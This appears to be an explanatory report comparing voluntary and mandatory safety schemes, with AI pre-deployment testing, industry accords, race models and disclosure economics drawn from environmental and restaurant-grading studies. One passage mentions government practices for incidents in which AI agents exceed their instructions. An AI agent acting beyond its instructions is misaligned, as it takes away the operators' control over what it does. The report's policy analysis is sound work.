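# Voluntary and mandatory adoption of safety standards and evaluation sharing

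## What makes a safety scheme voluntary or mandatory, and how can its success be judged?

Firms that make hazardous products work under a mix of voluntary schemes and mandates. A voluntary scheme is one that a firm may decline or leave without legal penalty, even if a government organised it. A mandate is a legal duty, and a firm that breaches it risks a penalty, an order or the loss of its market. In the United States, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have so far worked mostly under voluntary schemes, while drug makers work under one of the strictest mandates of any industry.

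In June 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to design a framework for early government access to powerful AI models. Under his order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers "would be able to" give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The framework covers models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets. The White House had finalised it by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers can legally decline to give access, and the order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

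The U.S. safety scheme for new drugs is mandatory. *New drugs*, a section of the U.S. Code, prohibits anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the investigations into whether the drug is safe and whether it works.

Officials look at both drugs and AI models before they reach the public. A drug stays off the market if its maker sends no data, whereas an AI model is released on schedule even if its developer offers no access.

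### Developers, evaluations, frameworks and cards

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The frontier moves, so a model that counts as frontier one year may be ordinary the next. (This is awkward for anyone drafting a rule, and it is one reason to let an official reset the threshold, as the June order does.)

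A *pre-deployment evaluation* is a test of a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its public release. The developer usually runs these tests itself and sometimes lets outsiders run their own. The US government's tester, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took the name CAISSI in 2026. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not yet seen. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal hides what the model could do for a user who found a way round it.

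A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy stating which risks it tests for and what it will do at given thresholds. For instance, it might commit the company to tighter security once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. A *system card* (some companies call it a model card) is the document a developer publishes with a particular model to report its tests and safeguards. Readers often start with the system card to check whether a company kept to its framework, but the same company wrote both documents.

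### From a pledge to a licence

Between the AI developer's free choice and the drug maker's obligation lie several intermediate instruments. The table puts them in order of legal force.

| Instrument | Who sets the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pledge | The firm | The firm, or outsiders it invites | Bad publicity |
| Trade-association code | The industry body | Members themselves, or auditors the association brings in | Expulsion at most |
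| Agreement with a government | Government and firms together, or government alone with firms free to join | Whoever the agreement names, sometimes nobody | Usually nothing in law; sometimes the loss of a tax break or other benefit |
| Compulsory disclosure | Legislature or regulator | The regulator, often from the firm's own figures | A penalty for not reporting, but none under the same rule for the hazard reported |
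| Compulsory standard | Legislature or regulator | The regulator or an approved assessor | A penalty, an order or loss of market access |
| Licence | Legislature or regulator | The regulator, before sale | No licence, no lawful sale |

*How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, an article in Resources, cites McDonald's replacement of its foam burger boxes with paper as a unilateral commitment. An AI safety framework is also a unilateral commitment so long as no law requires it, and outside evaluation does not by itself change that. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluators, but the companies can limit those evaluators' access and stop using them, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, compares sponsors who judge their own schemes to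 students who grade an exam they also wrote.

A trade association can in principle discipline its members, but it has few ways to do so. US chemical firms launched a code called Responsible Care in 1989. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) found that through the code's first decade, members monitored themselves and the association had no record of expelling anyone. Fines would have raised antitrust concerns, and a member that disliked its punishment could have left. The Canadian version of the code provided for independent audits. The auditors checked whether a plant had the required management system, but according to Harrison they did not look at the plant's environmental performance.

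Agreements with governments vary more than anything else in the table. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord, which Mascellino (2026) described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models, empower an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee this work. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard pointed out in *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own, and no one can enforce the Accord in court.

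Denmark's energy agreements of the 1990s were much stricter. Energy-intensive firms could recover nearly all of a new carbon tax if they signed an efficiency agreement with the energy agency, but a firm that failed to carry out its agreement had to repay the full rebate. The agreements were still voluntary under the definition above, because a firm could decline and pay the full tax. Such strict terms were unusual. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 environmental agreements, in which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require monitoring at all.

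Compulsory disclosure is the first type of scheme in the table that a firm cannot opt out of. Since the late 1980s, US factories have had to report their toxic releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, though it does not require them to reduce those releases. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will similarly require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. A mandatory scheme can be less strict in practice than a voluntary one. American factories write their own release reports with little oversight and may estimate figures they have not measured, whereas a Danish firm in a "voluntary" agreement had to complete a verified energy audit or lose its rebate.

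A compulsory standard sets legal requirements for the product itself. The US car safety regulator crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. In the European Union, some high-risk AI systems will need an assessment by an outside body before they can enter the market. In October 2026, Biometric Update reported in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that the British Standards Institution was preparing to do such assessments for biometric systems, while selling assessments of other AI products to companies that want a certificate but aren't legally required to have one. The same assessor can therefore do similar work under both mandatory and voluntary schemes.

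A licence goes further by forbidding sale until the regulator agrees. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, comes close to requiring a licence. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Drug law has the opposite default, because a drug cannot be sold without an approval in force.

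### Following a standard and sharing what tests show

All of these instruments can apply to two different things: the standards a firm adopts and the information it shares with others. Evaluation sharing means giving governments, rivals, independent testers or the public either access to a model for testing or the results of tests.

Many schemes ask companies both to meet standards and to share information. In October 2026 CAISSI and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they include strictly limiting an agent's network access, which is a standard, and reporting incidents and near misses to the government, which is sharing. A company could follow either practice without the other.

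Companies join some schemes and not others. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test its models. Its chief executive attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the Accord, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A single label such as "participates in safety schemes" would not show this difference.

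### Uptake and compliance

People who call a scheme a success may mean that firms joined it (*uptake*), that they did what they promised (*compliance*), that something changed because of it (*effect*), or that it survived a change of government, competition or cost (*persistence*). A scheme can succeed in one of these senses without succeeding in the others.

Uptake is the easiest measure to count, but the number of members can mislead. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its 33/50 programme to reduce toxic releases in 1991, only 13% of the firms it contacted joined. But firms with larger releases were more likely to join, so members accounted for far more than 13% of the pollution. Uptake was much higher for Britain's climate agreements, which were part of a package with an energy tax and covered about 12,000 industrial sites, virtually every eligible one. Across its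 cases, the Resources article found that such financial incentives raised participation considerably but increased the effect on each participant only slightly.

Compliance depends on how much a firm promised. To join 33/50, a company only had to write to the EPA pledging some reduction, of any size, so the pledge was easy to keep. German industry made a pledge that looked harder in 1995, when it promised to lower fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005. Most of the commitments were met five years early, but in cement, the only industry with records long enough for a check, annual fuel efficiency had improved at about the same rate over the previous two decades.

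### Effect, and the need for a comparison group

Invented numbers can illustrate the German case. Suppose ten chemical plants sign a code promising 40% fewer accidents, and ten comparable plants refuse. Each group has 100 accidents in the year before the code and 60 a few years later. The members have kept their promise, but accidents fell just as much at the plants that refused, so the measured effect of the code is 40 − 40 = 0 percentage points. Cheaper sensors or stricter insurers may explain the fall in both groups.

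"Comparable" carries most of the weight in that example, because firms choose whether to join. Let M be the percentage cut that members make, N the cut that non-members make, and A the cut that the members would have made had the scheme never existed. Then

M − N = (M − A) + (A − N).

The term M − A is the true effect of the scheme. The term A − N is selection, the difference that would have existed anyway between firms that join and firms that stay out. An evaluator can observe M and N, but nobody can observe A.

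If a scheme's members cut accidents by 40% and non-members by 25%, the gap is 15 points. If the members had already ordered new equipment and would have reached 40% anyway, the scheme had no effect and the whole gap is due to selection. If they were instead troubled plants that would have managed only 10% alone, the true effect is 30 points, twice the gap. Both kinds of selection occur. Harrison suspects that firms already inclined to clean up joined 33/50 for the credit, while Lenox found that dirtier firms tended to join Responsible Care, a form of adverse selection. The comparison also understates the effect if non-members improve because they take the scheme as a sign that regulation is coming.

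The headline result of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme was much larger than the reduction that can be credited to it. The EPA asked firms to cut releases of 17 chemicals by 50% between 1988 and 1995, and releases fell by 55%. Harrison notes that more than a quarter of that reduction came before the programme began. Between 1990 and 1995, members cut their releases by 55% (by coincidence the same figure) and non-members cut theirs by 36%. The 19-point gap applies only to the members' share of the pollution, so it amounts to about 11% of total releases in 1990. She considers even this estimate too generous, because the firms that joined may have been more likely to cut releases anyway, and because an international treaty to protect the ozone layer already required firms to phase out two of the chemicals, which made up 27% of the reductions after 1990.

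Other researchers disagree with her in both directions. The summary in Resources puts the programme's effect at up to 28%, but also cites a study that left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found that participation raised emissions. Despite this disagreement, 33/50 seems to provide about the best evidence available, because the compulsory Toxics Release Inventory covered both members and non-members. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) relied on the inventory for this reason, citing evidence that firms bias the figures they disclose voluntarily.

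Evaluators can reduce the selection problem by matching each member with a similar non-member. Researchers did this for Climate Wise, a 1990s EPA programme to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, and found little or no effect on members' fuel use. Such a comparison is much harder for AI because only six companies signed the White House Accord, one of them (Nvidia) mainly makes chips, and there is no long series of mandatory incident data for comparing signatories with other companies. For some time, claims about the effect of AI schemes will have to rely on documents and changes in company conduct with known dates, which are weaker evidence than a matched comparison.

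Even a good comparison group shows only whether a scheme worked better than doing nothing. Someone choosing between a voluntary scheme and a law needs to know whether the scheme works better than the law, and firms often volunteer to head off a law. A scheme that cuts accidents by 5% is better than inaction, but it is a net loss if it displaced a rule that would have cut them by 20%. Harrison notes a double standard in which critics tend to measure regulation against perfect compliance, while supporters of voluntary schemes count any improvement on the present as a success.

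### Persistence

A scheme can lose its effect while it continues to run. Researchers detected small changes among Climate Wise members, but these were indistinguishable from zero after two years.

Legal requirements can also be short-lived. President Biden's order of October 2023 led to a requirement that AI companies report safety tests to the government under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents wide powers over industry (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*). The voluntary testing agreements survived the same change of government, and CAISI renegotiated them and signed new ones. But outsiders became less able to learn from the centre's work. The Associated Press reported that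 by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

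## Why do firms join voluntary safety schemes and then fall short of them?

A firm that joins a voluntary safety scheme takes on costs that no law imposes, so it usually expects something in return, often protection from the conduct of other firms in its industry. Lenox notes that after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, shares in other chemical companies fell too. He treats an industry's reputation as a commons, like a fishery, because every firm depends on it and any firm can damage it.

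Industries tend to adopt voluntary codes when the public distrusts the whole industry. American oil companies launched one in 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill. Drug makers had no plans for one, since patients feel the benefit of a medicine and think better of the companies that sell it. But even distrusted industries rarely adopt one. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, counted only about seven environmental codes among the thousands of national trade associations in the United States.

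Firms also join to forestall regulation, which chemical makers gave as one of their reasons for launching Responsible Care. If a law looks likely anyway, a firm may join in the hope of shaping it. AI developers that already publish safety frameworks, for example, will have less to change when New York's RAISE Act takes effect.

Other benefits go only to members. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members learn from one another at workshops and from the practices listed in the code, which helps most if a firm has not yet made the basic improvements. Membership can also help a firm defend itself after an accident, because it can argue that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent.

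Large and well-known companies have the most to lose when their industry has a bad reputation. King and Lenox argue that a company like DuPont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it gained from joining the scheme even if others contributed nothing. General Electric also made chemicals, but few people thought of it as a chemical company, so it had less to lose.

### Free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard

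If a code keeps regulators away from an industry, it also protects the firms that never signed it, and those firms save the cost of complying. This is free riding. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate it with two identical factories that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn 100. The regulator wants total emissions down from 20 to 16, and will impose a tax of 4 per unit if the factories don't get there by themselves. A cut in emissions lowers a factory's profit by the square of the cut:

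- If both factories cut 2 units, each earns 100 − 2² = 96.
- If only one acts, it must cut 4 units and earns 84, while the other still earns 100.
- If neither acts, the tax makes each of them cut 2 units and pay 32 on the remaining 8, so each earns 64.

A factory that expects the other to cut does best by doing nothing, which earns it 100 instead of 96. If it expects the other to do nothing, it does best by making the whole cut itself, which earns it 84 instead of 64. The industry therefore meets its target, but one factory does all the work, at a higher total cost than if they had shared it. Free riding doesn't always make a scheme fail, but the risk grows as the target gets harder. With a target of 12, a factory acting alone would earn 36, the same as under the tax, so it also becomes a stable outcome for neither factory to act.

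Voluntary schemes can suffer from adverse selection, in which the worst performers have the most to gain from joining. Suppose three developers would score 9, 6 and 3 on a safety inspection, but nobody inspects them, and outsiders credit every member with the average of 6. The worst developer gains 3 points of undeserved credit by joining. The best loses 3, and it may leave if it can prove its record another way. If it does, the average falls to 4.5, giving the middle developer a reason to leave too. King and Lenox compare this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay full price for a good one. This unravelling is not inevitable, and they found no sign that cleaner firms were quitting Responsible Care.

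Moral hazard arises after a firm has joined. Safety work costs money every year, but if outsiders can't check the work, a member gets the credit whether or not it does any. Vague promises make it easier to skip the work. King and Lenox observe that a chemical firm could have met a pledge to reduce waste just by using less paper in its offices. An AI developer that promises to test for dangerous capabilities can similarly choose how thoroughly to test.

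A scheme can limit adverse selection by screening applicants, but it needs to keep inspecting members to limit moral hazard. Neither measure affects firms that free-ride without applying to join.

### A game between two developers

Competition can make even a sincere member break its promise. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, have agreed to a testing standard that slows their releases. In each round they earn the following invented amounts, with A's listed first.

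| | B keeps the standard | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the standard | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A defects | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If the firms play only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whether the other cooperates (8 instead of 6) or defects (3 instead of 2), so both end up with 3 when they could have had 6.

Repetition can change the outcome. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of earning 1 in the next round. It is lower for a developer that is impatient or that may not survive to the next round. Suppose each developer keeps the standard until the other defects, and then defects forever. Keeping the standard is worth

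6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ),

and defecting is worth 8 now and 3 in every later round:

8 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the standard is at least as good when 6/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 6 ≥ 8 − 5δ, so

δ ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4.

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from defecting alone and the payoff when both defect. If the payoff from defecting alone rises from 8 to 14, the threshold becomes (14 − 6)/(14 − 3), or about 0.73. Many developers that would have kept the standard before will now break it. Even two very patient developers may fail to cooperate, because a developer that expects its rival to defect does best to defect too.

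Slow detection also raises the threshold. If k rounds pass before the rival responds, the defector collects 8 in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.4. With a lag of four rounds, δ must be at least 0.80, or at least 0.92 with the larger prize as well.

Cooperation is harder with more rivals because every one of them has to be patient enough. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of being patient enough, the chance that all of them are is 81% with two developers but only 53% with six. A winner-takes-most market increases the reward for winning. It can also remove the punishment for breaking an agreement, because a developer that captures the market with one early release may never face another round.

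*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma because people may overestimate the prize, and because racing is itself dangerous and makes opponents more likely to race. If the table's payoff for defecting against a cooperative rival should be 5 instead of 8, a developer that trusts its rival has no reason to break the standard, whatever its discount factor.

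Some AI executives talk as if trust were the problem. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

### Models of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race with no second round. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Teams also have a level of enmity, e, which runs from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). If no team knows anyone's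 capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses

s = μ/(en),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Each team is less likely to win in a crowded race, so it worries less about the danger of winning with an unsafe system. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether.

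Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster can become more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. In this two-team example, that knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This result depends on the assumption that teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other afterwards.

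Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time, and here openness helps. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any moment. In the simplest version its hazard, the rate at which it tends to arrive, is a constant λ. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. Which of these is stable depends on λ:

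- Below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, because racing pays better even if both firms race.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and expectations decide between them.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs for the hazard are 0.5 and 1. Delay matters most between them, where pacing survives only if firms see a rival's internal progress after a short lag. With a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.61 units of time for a hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. They therefore suggest that firms could benefit from an embedded evaluator, such as the independent testing group METR, that tracks the firms' unreleased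 models.

Their hopeful results rest on the strong assumptions that there are only two firms, that both know how large the hazard is, and that safety research advances at the same speed whatever they do. Pacing is also not always the most profitable form of cooperation. If the prize in the table above were 14, the developers would earn more by taking turns to defect (14 + 2 over two rounds) than by keeping the standard (6 + 6). For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh likewise find an equilibrium in which firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing, so cooperation between developers is not necessarily good for anyone else.

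In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm that stops can never restart, so trust in a rival's rationality becomes crucial. At intermediate levels of trust, transparency can do harm because a firm that can detect sooner whether its rival has stopped may wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. In that model, the winner gains a large advantage, while everyone suffers the catastrophe. A player that holds back gives up that advantage and is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival.

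In other models, the company that develops unsafely bears the risk itself. In the race described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe round of development moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but adds to its risk of losing everything it has earned. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what happens in such a race if each company is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe companies can each expect to earn 59. If one switches to unsafe development and avoids ruin, it can expect 121.6. Mutual safety is therefore stable only if the unsafe company's chance of ruin is at least 1 − 59/121.6, or about 52%, and below that both companies develop unsafely.

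Formal commitments can improve on this. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a similar model in which safe development is slower and costs more, and only unsafe developers bear the risk. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) lets developers choose whether to make a binding safety agreement, and finds socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario it considers. But this result assumes that peers or an institution punish developers who break the agreement, so it is weak evidence that a pledge without penalties, such as the White House Accord, would work.

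### The threat of regulation

A government can make restraint more attractive without passing a law. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a regulator negotiating with a firm, or with a representative of its industry, over how much to cut pollution. The firm takes part because the legislature may otherwise impose a rule.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argue that firms clean up just enough that consumers no longer find it worth the money and effort to campaign for a law. In their data on toxic chemicals, firms cut releases when membership of conservation groups rose. Maxwell and colleagues treat rising membership as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. The measure is imperfect, since conservationists are also customers, neighbours and employees, and may influence a firm in ways unrelated to the law.

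In a simplified case, whether a firm joins a voluntary scheme depends on how likely a mandate is if it refuses. Suppose joining costs the firm 10 and prevents a mandate that would cost it 40. If the mandate would otherwise arrive with probability p, refusing has an expected cost of 40p, so the firm joins only if 10 ≤ 40p, or p ≥ 0.25.

If p falls to 0.1, refusing costs only 4 on average, so the firm turns the scheme down. It will then agree only to a much weaker scheme, costing 4 or less. A firm that joined when p was 0.5 now has the same reason to leave, or to stay and do less.

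This arithmetic treats p as fixed. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003), both the threatened rule and its probability come out of the political process, which firms can influence by lobbying. The arithmetic also covers only one firm, so it leaves out free riding. It also leaves out any gain in reputation and the possibility that a firm would welcome a mandate that hurt its rivals more than itself.

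It also assumes that joining removes the threat completely. If joining only lowers p from 0.5 to 0.3, the firm saves 0.2 × 40 = 8, and a scheme that costs 10 isn't worth it.

Some evidence suggests that joining a voluntary scheme does lower the threat of regulation. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. A popular scheme may therefore weaken the threat that persuaded firms to join it. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) discusses the view that voluntary schemes work best under a strong regulatory threat. That view depends on the threat lasting after firms have joined.

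### Norms, shame and learning

Many sociologists think that these models leave out much of what makes people keep their commitments. In King and Lenox's summary of their case, a chief executive may dread looking bad in front of other chief executives, even at a closed meeting, and a code can change what managers regard as normal. Good practice also spreads through meetings and manuals, and firms adopt it willingly if it saves them money. In the two-developer game, these effects lower the value of defecting or raise the value of keeping the standard, so a scheme might last without any formal penalty.

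Lenox lists communities that have policed themselves. Some New England lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished, and the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised cheats. Because both groups punished offenders severely, they are better evidence that people can enforce rules without a state than that rules need no enforcement. Modern firms can't legally destroy a rival's property, and antitrust law forbids them from organising a boycott.

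King and Lenox set out opposing predictions about what members do after they join. The table adds two that follow from the models above.

| What to look at | Favours the incentive theory | Favours the norms theory |
|---|---|---|
| Members compared with similar non-members | Members improve less | Members improve more |
| The worst performers among members | They hide behind membership and stay poor | They improve the most |
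| Conduct after the threat of regulation fades | Effort soon falls | Effort continues |
| Conduct after independent checks begin | It improves sharply | It changes little |

Which firms join does less to distinguish the two theories, because a firm with a poor record has both the most to hide and the most to learn. Good practice may spread to non-members and hide a scheme's effect, so King and Lenox also ask whether the whole industry improved faster after the code began.

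For AI developers, the most useful evidence will probably come from times when a promise becomes hard to keep. If a developer still delays a release as promised after a rival has pulled ahead and the government has lost interest, that would support the norms theory. A developer that keeps its promises only while they are easy to keep provides no evidence either way.

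## Why do firms keep safety findings to themselves?

Firms would publish their safety findings without a law forcing them to if customers always took silence as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells closed boxes, each holding from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but can't lie about it. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, a sensible customer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise describes buyers who expect that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

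Suppose that firms' products have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each firm knows its own score, and that customers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no firm publishes its score, each earns 50, so any firm above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then know that the silent firms score between 0 and 50 and pay them only 25, so the firms above 25 publish too. The price for silent firms falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until only a firm that scores 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

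Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist who never sells to the same customer twice. On his assumptions, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing if lying is already illegal.

### What stops the unravelling

Even a modest cost of disclosure protects the worst firms. Suppose that publishing a score costs 10. If all firms below some threshold t stay silent, customers pay them the average of that group, t/2. A firm exactly at the threshold earns t − 10 by publishing, so it is indifferent when

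t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20.

Firms below 20 stay silent and earn 10 each. These are the firms outsiders most need to know about, but outsiders cannot tell a 19 from a 1. The threshold is always twice the cost of publishing, so if publishing cost 50, no firm would do it. Writing the report may be the smallest part of the cost of publishing a safety finding, since the firm also has to consider lawsuits and what its rivals might learn.

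Grossman also assumes that customers can easily check a claim after the sale, as when a buyer weighs a diamond. But he points out that no one can verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because it isn't detailed enough. "Our model is safe" is also too vague to verify. A statement that a model failed at a named task in 95 of 100 attempts is much easier to verify, provided that someone outside the company can repeat the test.

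Some firms have no result to disclose, a case that Dye analysed in 1985. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. If the test shows that the product is bad, the seller keeps quiet, and buyers can't tell him from a seller who learned nothing. (Selective publication of clinical trials caused similar trouble, since a doctor who saw no unfavourable trial couldn't know whether one existed.)

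To see how much cover this gives, take 100 firms with scores spread evenly as before and no cost of disclosure, but suppose that only half of them have tested their products. The 50 untested firms are silent because they have nothing to say, and their average quality is 50. Tested firms join them if their score is below the price that silent firms get. That price settles at about 41:

- About 21 of the tested firms score below 41, and their average is about 21.
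- The silent group therefore averages (50 × 50 + 21 × 21)/71, or about 41.

Customers can't tell silent firms with bad results from firms that never tested, so they overpay the firms with bad results and underpay the untested ones. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe the firms with bad results as riding on the coattails of the untested. Even if 90% of firms had tested, those with scores below 24 would still keep quiet.

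The argument also assumes that the audience notices silence and thinks hard about it. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015), a laboratory experiment with 324 people over 45 rounds. In each round, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers for more accurate ones. In theory, senders should show every number above 1. They showed 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time, but 2s only 44.5% of the time and 1s 11%.

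Senders benefited from hiding low numbers because receivers weren't suspicious enough. In a version with ten numbers, the hidden ones averaged 2.6, but receivers guessed 3.4. Receivers guessed more accurately when the experimenters told them the true number after every round, and senders then began to disclose all but the lowest numbers. Customers rarely get feedback like that, especially about faults that cause rare but severe harm.

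Omissions are even harder to notice when a product has many features. In the *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* experiment, senders could reveal two attributes instead of one. They expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing attribute when the other was disclosed, but receivers weren't. Readers of an AI developer's system card have a much harder task, because they have to think of the tests that the card doesn't mention.

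### Evidence from restaurant kitchens

Economists' best-known field test of disclosure is of restaurant hygiene grades. In late 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and within a month the county had passed a grading ordinance. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant they inspected a card showing an A, B or C, or the numerical score if it was below 70. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card. In cities that adopted the ordinance later or not at all, restaurants could choose whether to display it. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) used this difference to compare mandatory with voluntary display at 13,544 restaurants between 1996 and 1998.

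| | Compulsory display | Voluntary display |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in inspection scores | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Change in revenue, A-grade restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue of B and C restaurants | Well below the A-grade gain | Not distinguishable from the A-grade gain |

Inspection scores rose nearly as much where display was voluntary as where it was compulsory, which appears to give some support to unravelling. But restaurants in the voluntary cities may have been cleaning up because they expected display to become compulsory there too, and Jin and Leslie do not treat the similarity as strong evidence either way. Part of the rise also came from more generous grading, as inspectors began to give suspiciously many scores of exactly 90, the lowest A.

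The revenue figures are less encouraging, because a B or a C did not measurably reduce a restaurant's revenue where display was voluntary. Jin and Leslie suggest that the press had told people display was compulsory, so customers who saw no grade card assumed that the inspector hadn't come yet. If so, dirty restaurants that didn't display their grades were mistaken for uninspected ones, just as firms that withhold bad results are mistaken for firms that have none.

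Their most famous finding, that compulsory display cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began. Admissions were already falling from a peak in 1994. When they ran the original analysis on neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect".

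In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that grading in Los Angeles may have improved kitchens in nearby counties, but a regional outbreak seems a simpler explanation. The reanalysis by Ho and colleagues doesn't prove that grading was useless, since they say in a working-paper version that their improved methods could have missed even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

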